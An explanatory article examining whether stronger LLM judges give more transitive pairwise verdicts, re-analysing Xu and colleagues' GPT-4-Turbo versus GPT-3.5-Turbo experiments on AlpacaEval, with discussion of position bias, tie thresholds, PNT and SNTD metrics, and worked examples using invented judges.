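# Judge strength and transitivity: whether stronger LLM judges are more consistent, and whether weaker ones follow bias instead of quality

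## How language models compare answers in pairs, and what transitivity requires

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads two answers to the same instruction and says which is better. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, produce training signals and fill public leaderboards, mostly because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. A judge may prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and then C to A, which leaves no best answer among the three. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found more inconsistency of this kind with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge than with the more capable GPT-4-Turbo. They proposed that the weaker model cannot tell good answers from bad, so its biases determine its verdicts. To assess whether that holds more widely, it helps to know how a judge's output becomes a ranking and to define a few terms that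 researchers use loosely.

### From a prompt to a win rate

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They used a model as the judge because a request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no answer key, so no simple program can mark the result. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. A judge can also grade each answer alone, but grades may miss small differences between two good answers. Pairwise verdicts tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgment, according to *Who can we trust?* (2026).

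In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, the judge is given an instruction and two outputs, labelled "m" and "M", and must reply with only the label of the better output. It cannot declare a tie. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next, so the evaluator can calculate a preference probability as well as read the label. Suppose the judge assigns 0.72 to "m", 0.18 to "M" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. Dividing 0.72 by the two labels' total of 0.90 gives 0.80, the judge's preference probability for the first output.

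*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a benchmark turns pairwise comparisons into a score for each model. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

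Benchmarks use a fixed baseline to reduce the number of comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 instructions of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. Comparing each model with a single baseline takes about a tenth of that.

### What the baseline assumes

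With a fixed baseline, the judge compares each leaderboard model's answers only with the baseline's. Ranking two models from these results relies on transitivity, which means that if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The clearest violation is a cycle, in which the judge strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The table below shows how a cycle affects a leaderboard. Its three models are invented, and each entry is the row model's win rate (%) against the column's baseline.

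| | Baseline A | Baseline B | Baseline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 50 |

With A as the baseline, the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the baseline, it is A, B, C, and with C as the baseline, it is B, C, A. Each model ranks first once and last once, even though the answers are the same each time.

Even without cycles, the ranking can depend on which answer is used as the baseline. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 52% of the time. There is no cycle, and A beats both of the others more often than not. Yet ranking by win rate against C puts B (55%) above A (52%), and ranking by win rate against A puts C (48%) above B (45%). The choice of baseline stops mattering only if A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

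A ranking can change with the baseline even if the judge's preferences are not cyclic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried all 22 models as baselines and got the poorest rankings from very strong and very weak ones, in large part because those comparisons gave too little information. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 instructions, so with o3 as the baseline, those instructions could not help rank the other models.

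### A single scale of quality

The usual standard for how win rates ought to line up is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each competitor gets one score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Under the formula, odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and if B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33. The odds of A beating C should then be 3.5, a win rate of 78%. If a judge prefers A to C only 70% of the time, its preferences contain no cycle, but they do not come from a single scale. In the 55–55–52 example, the formula predicts 60%, but the judge gave 52%.

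Transitivity can be checked in the verdicts on one instruction or in win rates averaged over hundreds of instructions, and the two checks can give different results. For example, a judge might rank the answers A, B, C on a third of the instructions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but A beats B on two thirds of the instructions, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds, so the averages form a cycle that appears on no single instruction. In voting theory, this is called Condorcet's paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes the same mechanism to explain cycles that appear when researchers pool repeated answers from one model. Averaging can also hide cycles. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on half the instructions, and reverses all three preferences on the other half,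 every win rate is 50%.

Average win rates can differ from the Bradley-Terry prediction even when the judge is faultless. Suppose that on half the instructions, A beats B with probability 0.90 and B beats C with probability 0.90, so the formula predicts that A beats C with probability of about 0.99. On the other half, all three answers are equally good. Averaged over all instructions, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Applying the formula to the first two averages would predict 84% for the third. The ten-point gap comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of instructions.

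### Order swaps and ties

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, in both orders, and each time preferred whichever came first. The standard check is an order swap, in which the judge compares the same pair twice, once in each order. If the preferred answer changes, this is called an order flip.

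When a judge changes its choice after two answers swap places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, because presentation order cannot change which answer is better. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Such flips therefore reveal errors without an answer key. The researchers gave four judges pairs of news summaries of closely matched length and required them to choose one from each pair. The judges flipped on between 24% and 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

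Some evaluators assign the order of the two answers at random, which balances position bias over many instructions but leaves it in each verdict. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and call everything else a tie. Xu and colleagues average the preference probabilities from the two orders and call the result a tie if the average falls between 0.475 and 0.525, a range known as the tie threshold.

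The last two rules can give different results. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 in first position and 0.30 in second, the verdict has flipped, so the pair is a tie under Zheng and colleagues' rule. But the average is 0.625, so A wins under the threshold rule. A tie under the threshold rule is also ambiguous, because it can come from 0.51 and 0.49, which show almost no preference, or from 0.95 and 0.05, which show a strong preference for whichever answer comes first. Other prompts let the judge declare a tie, so a pair may get a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues count that as a disagreement but keep it separate from order flips.

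Ties also create more ways for three verdicts to be inconsistent. With ties allowed, each of the three pairs has three possible outcomes, which makes 27 combinations. Thirteen of them fit some ranking in which answers may share a place. The other 14 are non-transitive. Two of these are cycles, and 12 include at least one tie, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and A over C. (Xu and colleagues' appendix also lists 14, but two of those, as printed, do fit a ranking, apparently because of a slip of notation.) In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trace most of the transitivity failures in their data to ties.

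A judge can produce a tie pattern even when it scores answers consistently. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and gives A 0.52 against B, and B 0.52 against C. The formula then gives A 0.54 against C. Under the tie threshold, the first two results are ties and the third is a win, so the three results count as non-transitive. A figure that pools cycles with tie patterns therefore partly measures how often answers are close, whichever judge is used.

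### Consistency, transitivity and accuracy

People use "consistent" to describe three separate properties of a judge. They may mean that it gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, that its verdicts form a ranking, or sometimes just that it is good.

A judge is consistent under repetition if the same prompt with the same settings yields the same verdict. This is not guaranteed, because language models normally pick their tokens partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on chatbot conversations. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two smaller OpenAI models disagreed with their own majority verdict in 13.6% of 50 repeats on average, though the order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so some of that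 may be position bias. Switching off the random sampling makes a judge repeat its verdicts, but Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges on a test of whether summaries were faithful to their articles.

Accuracy means that the verdicts match a standard independent of the judge, such as human votes or a known right answer. Perfect accuracy against a fixed ranking would bring the other two properties with it. Short of perfection, a judge can have any one of the three without the others, as some invented judges show:

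- A judge that always picks whichever answer wins on two of three surface features, say length, number of headings and number of examples, repeats itself every time. It can still cycle, for the same reason that majority votes can, and it ignores quality.
- A judge that shuffles all the answers into a random order at the start of each run, and rules by that order, is transitive within every run. The next run will contradict it, and neither run has anything to do with quality.
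- A judge that picks the better answer with a probability of 0.8, independently each time, is right 80% of the time. It agrees with its own earlier verdict only 68% of the time, and it produces cycles on 16% of triples. (Tossing a coin would produce them on 25%.)

In practice, the most important case is a judge that is consistent but inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human ratings. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score for 92.3% of the answers and had a correlation of 0.340. The models scored answers individually instead of comparing them in pairs, and all the answers came from one very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply in other settings. In *A Judge Should Know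 What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap by editing the material being judged. Judges that rarely changed a verdict after an edit that should not matter (a score of 0.945 out of 1) scored only 0.319 for responding to edits that should matter.

### The two claims

Xu and colleagues found that stronger judges are more transitive, which is the strength claim. Their explanation, the bias claim, is that weaker judges are less transitive because they cannot detect the difference in quality between answers, so position, length and other surface features decide the verdict. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, since stronger judges could be more transitive for a different reason, such as less random noise in their verdicts.

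Testing whether stronger judges are more consistent requires a measure of strength that doesn't itself depend on consistency. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recounts how the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced the counting of circular triads, which are cycles among three items, as a test of a judge's reliability. If this test were used to measure the strength of LLM judges, stronger judges would be more consistent by definition. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get a top score, because it would repeat its choices and ranking by length never produces a cycle. Strength must therefore be measured separately, for example by a score on a general capability benchmark or by model size within one family.

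## The experiment behind the claim: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same answers

Xu and colleagues compared a stronger judge with a weaker one as part of a study of whether AlpacaEval's fixed baseline is safe. The AlpacaEval leaderboard publishes every model's answers to its 805 instructions, which include information searches and coding problems. The researchers used the published answers of 20 models, from the small Vicuna-13B up to GPT-4o.

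### Four triplets

Xu and colleagues compared the two judges on four sets of three models, or triplets. They chose the models by leaderboard win rate so that the gaps between them would be wide in some triplets and narrow in others.

| Triplet | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wide gaps | GPT-4o (51.3%) | Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%) | Mistral-7B (14.7%) |
| Wide, then narrow | GPT-4o (51.3%) | Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%) | Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) |
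| Narrow, then wide | Yi-34B (29.7%) | Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%) | Mistral-7B (14.7%) |
| Two narrow gaps | Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%) | Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | GPT-4, March 2023 version (22.1%) |

On each instruction, the judge compared A with B, B with C, and A with C, using AlpacaEval's own prompt. It evaluated each pair twice in each order, with random sampling switched off. The second call guards against the small variations that OpenAI's service produces even without random sampling. The judge's preference for each pair was the average of the four probabilities. One triplet took 12 calls per instruction, or 9,660 calls for each judge.

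The gaps between the models are differences in AlpacaEval win rates, which are based on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments. A "narrow gap" therefore means that GPT-4-Turbo itself, rather than an independent standard, found two models close. People sometimes disagree with it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the ratings adjusted for length and formatting are 1148 for Qwen1.5-72B, 1100 for Yi-34B and 1067 for Mistral-7B. By these ratings, Qwen1.5-72B is better than Yi-34B, and the supposedly narrow gap between them in the third triplet is wider than the gap between Yi-34B and Mistral-7B.

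### How PNT and SNTD work

The first measure, the percentage of non-transitive cases, is a simple count:

PNT = 100 × (instructions with a non-transitive pattern) / (all instructions)

The tie threshold determines which verdicts count as ties. PNT doesn't measure how severe a violation of transitivity is. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, PNT counts a probability of 0 for A over C the same as one of 0.49, although 0.49 is much closer to fitting a ranking.

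So Xu and colleagues added a second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, which works on the probabilities themselves. Write p(AB) for the judge's probability of preferring A to B, and s(AB) for its log-odds, ln[p(AB) / (1 − p(AB))]. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain, so any two pairs predict the third:

q(AB) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(AC) − s(BC)])

The other two predictions, q(BC) and q(AC), follow in the same way. In the earlier example where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 70%, the predictions are 50%, 61% and 78%. The distance between an observed and a predicted probability is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie:

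D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2, where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

SNTD combines the three distances, and the reported figure is the average over instructions:

SNTD ∝ D(p(AB), q(AB)) + D(p(BC), q(BC)) + D(p(AC), q(AC))

It is zero only if the three probabilities fit one Bradley-Terry scale exactly.

Confident verdicts can produce a high SNTD even when they contain no cycle or other non-transitive pattern. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.99. These preferences form a perfect ranking. But because A and B beat C equally often, the formula predicts that the judge will prefer A to B with probability 0.50, far below the observed 0.99.

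### The main result

The table gives PNT for both judges, with the number of instructions behind each percentage. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Triplet | GPT-4-Turbo PNT | GPT-3.5-Turbo PNT | GPT-4-Turbo SNTD | GPT-3.5-Turbo SNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wide gaps | 3.98% (32; 2.8–5.6%) | 21.37% (172; 18.7–24.3%) | 0.1121 | 0.2654 |
| Wide, then narrow | 5.96% (48; 4.5–7.8%) | 22.48% (181; 19.7–25.5%) | 0.1336 | 0.2586 |
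| Narrow, then wide | 3.98% (32; 2.8–5.6%) | 22.86% (184; 20.1–25.9%) | 0.1215 | 0.2625 |
| Two narrow gaps | 8.45% (68; 6.7–10.6%) | 20.87% (168; 18.2–23.8%) | 0.1431 | 0.2629 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 2.5 to 6 times as many non-transitive patterns as GPT-4-Turbo. The intervals for the two judges are far apart, so chance in the choice of instructions cannot explain the difference.

GPT-4-Turbo's rate also rises as the models get closer, though with these four triplets only the difference between the two extremes, 32 instructions against 68, is clear. Xu and colleagues found firmer evidence for this trend when they ran GPT-4-Turbo alone on all 1,140 triplets that the 20 models can form. Both PNT and SNTD peaked where the win-rate gaps were near zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stays at a little over a fifth of the instructions whether the models are far apart or close.

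The intervals do not account for the choice of models. Each scenario has only one triplet. The four triplets are not independent tests, because Qwen1.5-72B is in all of them and three pairs of models each appear in two. Replacing Mistral-7B with another weak model could have changed the numbers by more than the intervals indicate.

### The hypothesis and its support

Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's result to "its inability to distinguish the quality differences among outputs". They expect this because GPT-3.5-Turbo follows instructions less well than most of the models it was judging. They say this inability "leads to preferences driven by bias predominantly". The flat line fits that account, since a judge that cannot distinguish quality should behave the same whether the answers are close in quality or far apart.

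Their direct evidence concerns position bias, measured by how often a judge's verdict flipped when the order of the two answers was swapped. GPT-4-Turbo flipped on 19% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the pair of models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 73% to 83%. They then called an instruction ambiguous if at least one of its three pairs flipped. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 96% of instructions were ambiguous in every triplet. The contrast with GPT-4-Turbo is smaller than that figure suggests, because one flip in three is enough. GPT-4-Turbo's share was 56% with two wide gaps and 73% with two narrow ones.

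Almost all the non-transitive patterns came from ambiguous instructions. Across the four triplets, GPT-4-Turbo produced 180 such patterns, and only two came from the 1,138 instructions where no pair flipped. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced none on instructions of that kind, but it had only 130 of them. Xu and colleagues conclude from the two exceptions that position bias is not the only cause. They say a judge's own criteria can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, when answers are close, but two instructions are weak evidence for this second cause.

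The distribution of preferences supports the same conclusion. When GPT-3.5-Turbo saw each pair in one randomly chosen order, its probabilities clustered at the two ends of the scale. On the triplet with two wide gaps, 38% fell in the lowest bin, near 0, and 48% in the highest, near 1. Averaging over both orders moved most of them to the middle, with 62% in the narrow bin around 0.5. This shows that the judge usually gave a strong preference to whichever answer was in the favoured position. GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities on the same triplet leaned heavily towards the higher-ranked model with or without averaging, and only 11% of its averages fell in the middle bin.

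Finally, they measured how far each preference moved when the answers changed places and added up the three movements, which gives a position difference between 0 and 3 for every instruction and triplet. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, PNT rose from 0.05% in the lowest of six bins to 40% in the highest:

| Position difference | 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 1–1.5 | 1.5–2 | 2–2.5 | 2.5–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
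| PNT | 0.05% | 0.53% | 2.64% | 8.91% | 27.29% | 40.21% |

Some of this very steep rise is due to arithmetic. If a preference moves by 0.95 or more when the order changes, the average of the two orders must fall within the tie threshold (0.475 to 0.525), so the pair counts as a tie. Strong position effects therefore create ties, and most non-transitive patterns require at least one tie. The same problem affects the comparison between ambiguous and unambiguous instructions. A pair that doesn't flip has both its probabilities on the same side of 0.5, so it can only count as a tie if both are very close to 0.5.

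Flipping and non-transitivity could also both result from close answers, without either causing the other. A judge is more likely to flip its verdict, and more likely to give non-transitive verdicts, when two answers are about equally good.

### Without the tie threshold

An appendix repeats the analysis without the threshold, so any average above 0.5 counts as a win. Exact ties then almost never happen, so PNT is effectively the rate of cycles.

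| Triplet | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Two wide gaps | 0.25% (2; 0.1–0.9%) | 1.12% (9; 0.6–2.1%) |
| Wide, then narrow | 1.24% (10; 0.7–2.3%) | 0.99% (8; 0.5–1.9%) |
| Narrow, then wide | 0.99% (8; 0.5–1.9%) | 1.86% (15; 1.1–3.1%) |
| Two narrow gaps | 2.86% (23; 1.9–4.3%) | 1.99% (16; 1.2–3.2%) |

(For GPT-3.5-Turbo's second entry, the appendix table prints 0.25%, or two instructions, but the accompanying chart shows eight. The chart's numbers add up to 805, so the table above follows it.)

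Without the threshold, the gap between the judges disappears. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles is lower in two of the four triplets and higher in the other two, and the intervals overlap in all four. In total, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 48 cycles and GPT-4-Turbo 43. With the threshold, they produced 705 and 180 non-transitive patterns. Any cycle found with the threshold is also a cycle without it, so at least 93% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 705 patterns and at least 76% of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 must have involved a tie.

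Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was now minimal. Their explanation is that averaging over both orders removes position bias, but the judge still can't assess quality, so its choices follow other fixed biases, which can produce a consistent ranking. They name preferences for long answers and for particular label tokens. Only the length preference seems able to produce such a ranking here, because the prompt always labels the first answer "m" and the second "M", so averaging over the orders largely cancels any label preference along with position bias.

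It is at least as plausible that GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements depend weakly on quality and that its position bias usually masks this. In the triplet with two wide gaps, after averaging, it favoured the higher-ranked model in 27% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 11%, with the rest in the middle bin. The leaderboard's uncorrected win rates also reward length, so this preference could come from length, quality or both, and the experiment does not separate them.

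Whatever their source, the preferences that remain are far from random. GPT-3.5-Turbo tied about 60% of its pairs but had a PNT of only 21% to 23%. Because PNT counts a three-way tie as transitive, the model must have tied all three pairs on at least a quarter of the instructions. If its small preferences inside the tie band were random, removing the threshold would have produced cycles on a quarter of those instructions, or more than 6% of the total. The actual figure was 1% to 2%. The threshold therefore discards small preferences that mostly fit a ranking.

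Xu and colleagues keep the threshold in their main analysis because they regard a tie as a sign that the judge is uncertain, and because the threshold limits the influence of the other biases. This is reasonable for detecting uncertainty, but less so if "non-transitive" is taken to mean that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as most readers will take it. They report results only for thresholds of 0.05 and zero, so it isn't clear how quickly the gap between the judges grows as the threshold increases.

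They also point out that GPT-3.5-Turbo's SNTD remains high without the threshold. The SNTD formula never uses the threshold, so the figures in the two tables are identical. SNTD does show that GPT-3.5-Turbo's probabilities fit a single Bradley-Terry scale worse than GPT-4-Turbo's do, but, as the 0.99 example showed, probabilities can fit the scale badly even when the ranking is perfect.

### One order or two

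The same appendix contains what may be the best evidence for both claims. Xu and colleagues reran the four triplets with the answers in a single random order for each comparison, again with and without the threshold. Adding up the four triplets gives 3,220 sets of three verdicts per judge:

| How the judge's preference was obtained | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| One random order, tie threshold | 248 (7.7%) | 638 (19.8%) |
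| One random order, no threshold | 227 (7.0%) | 625 (19.4%) |
| Average of both orders, tie threshold | 180 (5.6%) | 705 (21.9%) |
| Average of both orders, no threshold | 43 (1.3%) | 48 (1.5%) |

When each pair is shown in one random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, produces more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo, and the threshold barely matters. Its cycle rate of 19.4% is not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give. This is expected if the judge mostly follows position, because a random order then makes its choices nearly random. Averaging over both orders removes 92% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles and 81% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Averaging four calls also smooths out random variation between calls, but with sampling switched off, that variation should be small compared with the effect of order on a judge that changes its verdict on three pairs in four when the order is swapped.

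When each pair is judged in a single order, as a low-budget evaluation would do, the results support the claim that stronger judges are more consistent. They also support it for averaged verdicts if inconsistent patterns involving ties count as failures. If only circular preferences count, the claim fails for these two judges after averaging. The results give good support to the claim that weaker judges follow bias, as far as position bias is concerned. The evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo ignores quality is much weaker. A judge that ignored quality completely and always chose the first answer would tie every pair after averaging, so its PNT would be zero.

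The table also changes the practical advice on swapping answer order. Without the tie threshold, swapping helps GPT-3.5-Turbo even more than GPT-4-Turbo. In the main text, Xu and colleagues suggest that swapping may backfire with weak judges, because they find that, compared with a random order, it reduces GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive patterns on ambiguous instructions by 17% to 44% but slightly increases GPT-3.5-Turbo's. That increase appears only with the threshold, which turns cycles into tie patterns.

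### Changing the prompt

If position bias drives non-transitivity, a prompt that reduces order flips should also reduce non-transitive patterns. Xu and colleagues tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the triplet with two narrow gaps. Some asked the judge to write a short explanation before its verdict (chain-of-thought reasoning), some supplied a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the instruction, and some let the judge declare a tie.

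| Prompt | Instructions with no flip | Non-transitive, with threshold | Non-transitive, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Chain of thought | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Chain of thought, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Chain of thought, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Chain of thought, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

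Chain of thought reduced position bias. The number of instructions on which no pair flipped rose from 217 to 301, and the share of individual comparisons that flipped fell from 40% to 29%. But non-transitive patterns and cycles both more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the bias claim, because the same judge, on the same answers, became less sensitive to order but also less transitive.

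One possible reason is that once the judge has written an explanation favoring one answer, the label that follows is close to certain. A flip then gives probabilities near 1 and 0, which average almost exactly 0.5. That would produce more tie patterns from fewer flips, but it would not obviously explain the extra cycles.

For direct verdicts, the checklist's benefit was four instructions out of 805, too few to distinguish from no effect, and the number of cycles didn't change. With chain of thought, the checklist made results somewhat worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Letting the judge declare ties increased order flips. Compared with plain chain of thought, it slightly reduced the non-transitivity count with the threshold, from 153 to 144, but nearly doubled it without the threshold, from 47 to 92.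 The 92 probably include patterns with declared ties, which aren't cycles. All of these results come from one judge and one triplet.

### From verdicts to rankings

Inconsistent verdicts on single instructions mostly did not disturb the leaderboard. When GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were averaged over both orders and all 805 instructions, the 20 models formed no cycle. When Xu and colleagues used one random call per comparison, Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus formed a cycle, with each win rate within about two points of 50%.

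Rankings still depended on the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each had a 50% win rate against the other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. Against Llama-3-70B the order reversed, with GPT-4-Turbo at 67% and GPT-4o at 68%. Only a fifth of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, one for each possible baseline. Differences this small can arise from mixing easy and hard instructions, so they do not by themselves show that the judge's decisions were inconsistent.

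Their remedy is a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into scores. With a correction for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. A variant called Swim needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model only with opponents near its own level, and it gives almost the same ranking.

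### A third judge and a second benchmark

The first version of the paper tested only two judges, both from OpenAI, which is too few to show a trend. The two models also differ in more than strength, including in their training data, and any of those differences could explain the gap in their results. The published version adds a third OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same four triplets. Xu and colleagues count it as stronger than GPT-4-Turbo because it ranks higher on Chatbot Arena. Its PNT, in the order of the tables above, was 3.35%, 3.60%, 3.98% and 3.60%, lower than GPT-4-Turbo's on three triplets and equal on the other. Its SNTD was lower on all four.

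That fits the strength claim, if one accepts Chatbot Arena as the measure of strength. It records which models' answers people prefer, and a small, cheap model can do well there without being the more capable one. GPT-4o-mini's PNT also barely changes with the gaps between the models. The same flatness in GPT-3.5-Turbo was supposed to show that it couldn't recognize quality, but GPT-4o-mini has one sixth as many non-transitive patterns as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

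All three judges also compared answers to 200 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users, using partly different triplets. The table shows how many of the 200 prompts produced a non-transitive pattern under the tie threshold.

| Triplet | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wide gaps | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| Wide, then narrow | 35 | 6 | 3 |
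| Narrow, then wide | 49 | 5 | 11 |
| Two narrow gaps | 56 | 10 | 10 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo again does much worse than the other two. But this time its rate rises from 17% with two wide gaps to 28% with two narrow ones, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. On these prompts, the weakest judge did respond to how close the models were, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it could not tell their answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are nearly tied, with 25 and 26 patterns over the four triplets.

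GPT-4o-mini, the newest of the three judges, dates from July 2024, and later studies have had larger panels of newer models judge the same answers. The appendix gives threshold-free counts only for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-4-Turbo's advantage there comes mostly from ties. It is unclear whether the same is true of GPT-4o-mini's advantage on AlpacaEval or whether that advantage extends to cycles.

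## What different biases do to transitivity, worked out on simple model judges

Counts of inconsistent verdicts alone do not show which mechanism produced them, because some very different judging rules produce the same counts. An invented judge follows a known rule, so its counts can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A judge that guesses

A judge that ignores the answers and tosses a fair coin for each pair produces a cycle among three answers 25% of the time. The three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings, one for each way to order the answers, and two are cycles, one in each direction.

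If the judge can also declare ties, and all three results are equally likely, 14 of the 27 possible patterns are non-transitive. That is a rate of 52%, more than double the rate without ties, although the judge still picks at random.

More generally, let t be the probability of a tie, and assume that the three verdicts are independent of one another.

| Ties among the three pairs | Probability | Share that is non-transitive |
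|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − t)³ | A quarter |
| One | 3t(1 − t)² | Half |
| Two | 3t²(1 − t) | All |
| Three | t³ | None |

Two ties and a win always conflict, because if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A should tie with C. With one tie, the tied answers must either both beat the third answer or both lose to it, which happens half the time. Adding up the rows gives

PNT = 3t²(1 − t) + 1.5t(1 − t)² + 0.25(1 − t)³

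The rate starts at 25% with no ties, peaks at about 60% when the judge ties 55% of its pairs, and falls to zero when it ties all of them. Ties also raise the maximum possible inconsistency. Four answers form four triples, and without ties at most two of them can be cycles. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) points out that with ties, all four can be inconsistent at once. This happens, for example, if A beats B, C beats D and every other pair ties.

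Independent guessing doesn't describe GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model tied only about 60% of its pairs, and at t = 0.6 the formula gives 59%, well above the model's actual figure. At t = 0.92 the formula gives 21%, which is close, but a judge with that t would tie nearly every pair and guess the rest.

Guessing comes closer to matching GPT-3.5-Turbo if the ties are clustered. Suppose a judge ties all three pairs on half the instructions and guesses on the other half, with a 20% chance of a tie on each pair. It ties 60% of all pairs and has a PNT of 21%, both of which match GPT-3.5-Turbo. But it also produces strict cycles on 6% of all instructions, while GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on at most 2%, even without the tie threshold. A match on PNT is weak evidence for any mechanism unless the rates of ties and cycles also match.

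### A judge that is partly guessing

A judge can also respond to quality but make random errors. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, drawing each verdict at random from its probabilities, and compares three answers with qualities of 4, 2 and 0. It prefers the better answer 88% of the time in each neighbouring pair and 98% of the time in the outer pair, so it produces a cycle 2.8% of the time. A second judge, with log-odds a fifth as large, prefers the better answer only 60% of the time in each neighbouring pair and 69% in the outer pair, so it produces a cycle 22% of the time. Neither judge has any bias, so weak sensitivity to quality can cause cycles through noise alone.

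With independent errors around a single Bradley-Terry scale, the rate of strict cycles cannot exceed 25%, which it reaches when the three answers are equally good. A higher rate would therefore point to a systematic cause.

For a noisy judge of this kind, most cycles come from answers that are close in rank. *Can LLMs Rank?* works out what this implies for equally spaced items. As more items extend the range, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, but the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of items. Doubling the number of items therefore cuts the expected share of triples that are cycles to about a quarter of its earlier value, although the judge is no better at any single comparison. This makes cycle rates hard to compare between studies with different numbers of models.

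### A judge that always picks the first answer

A judge that always picks the first answer makes no random errors, but its results depend entirely on how the evaluator orders the pairs.

| Order in which the evaluator presents the pairs | Verdicts | Non-transitive |
|---|---|---|
| By list: A before B, B before C, A before C | A over B, B over C, A over C | 0% |
| In a circle: A before B, B before C, C before A | A over B, B over C, C over A | 100% |
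| At random for each pair | Six rankings and two cycles, equally likely | 25% |
| Both orders, averaged | Three ties | 0% |

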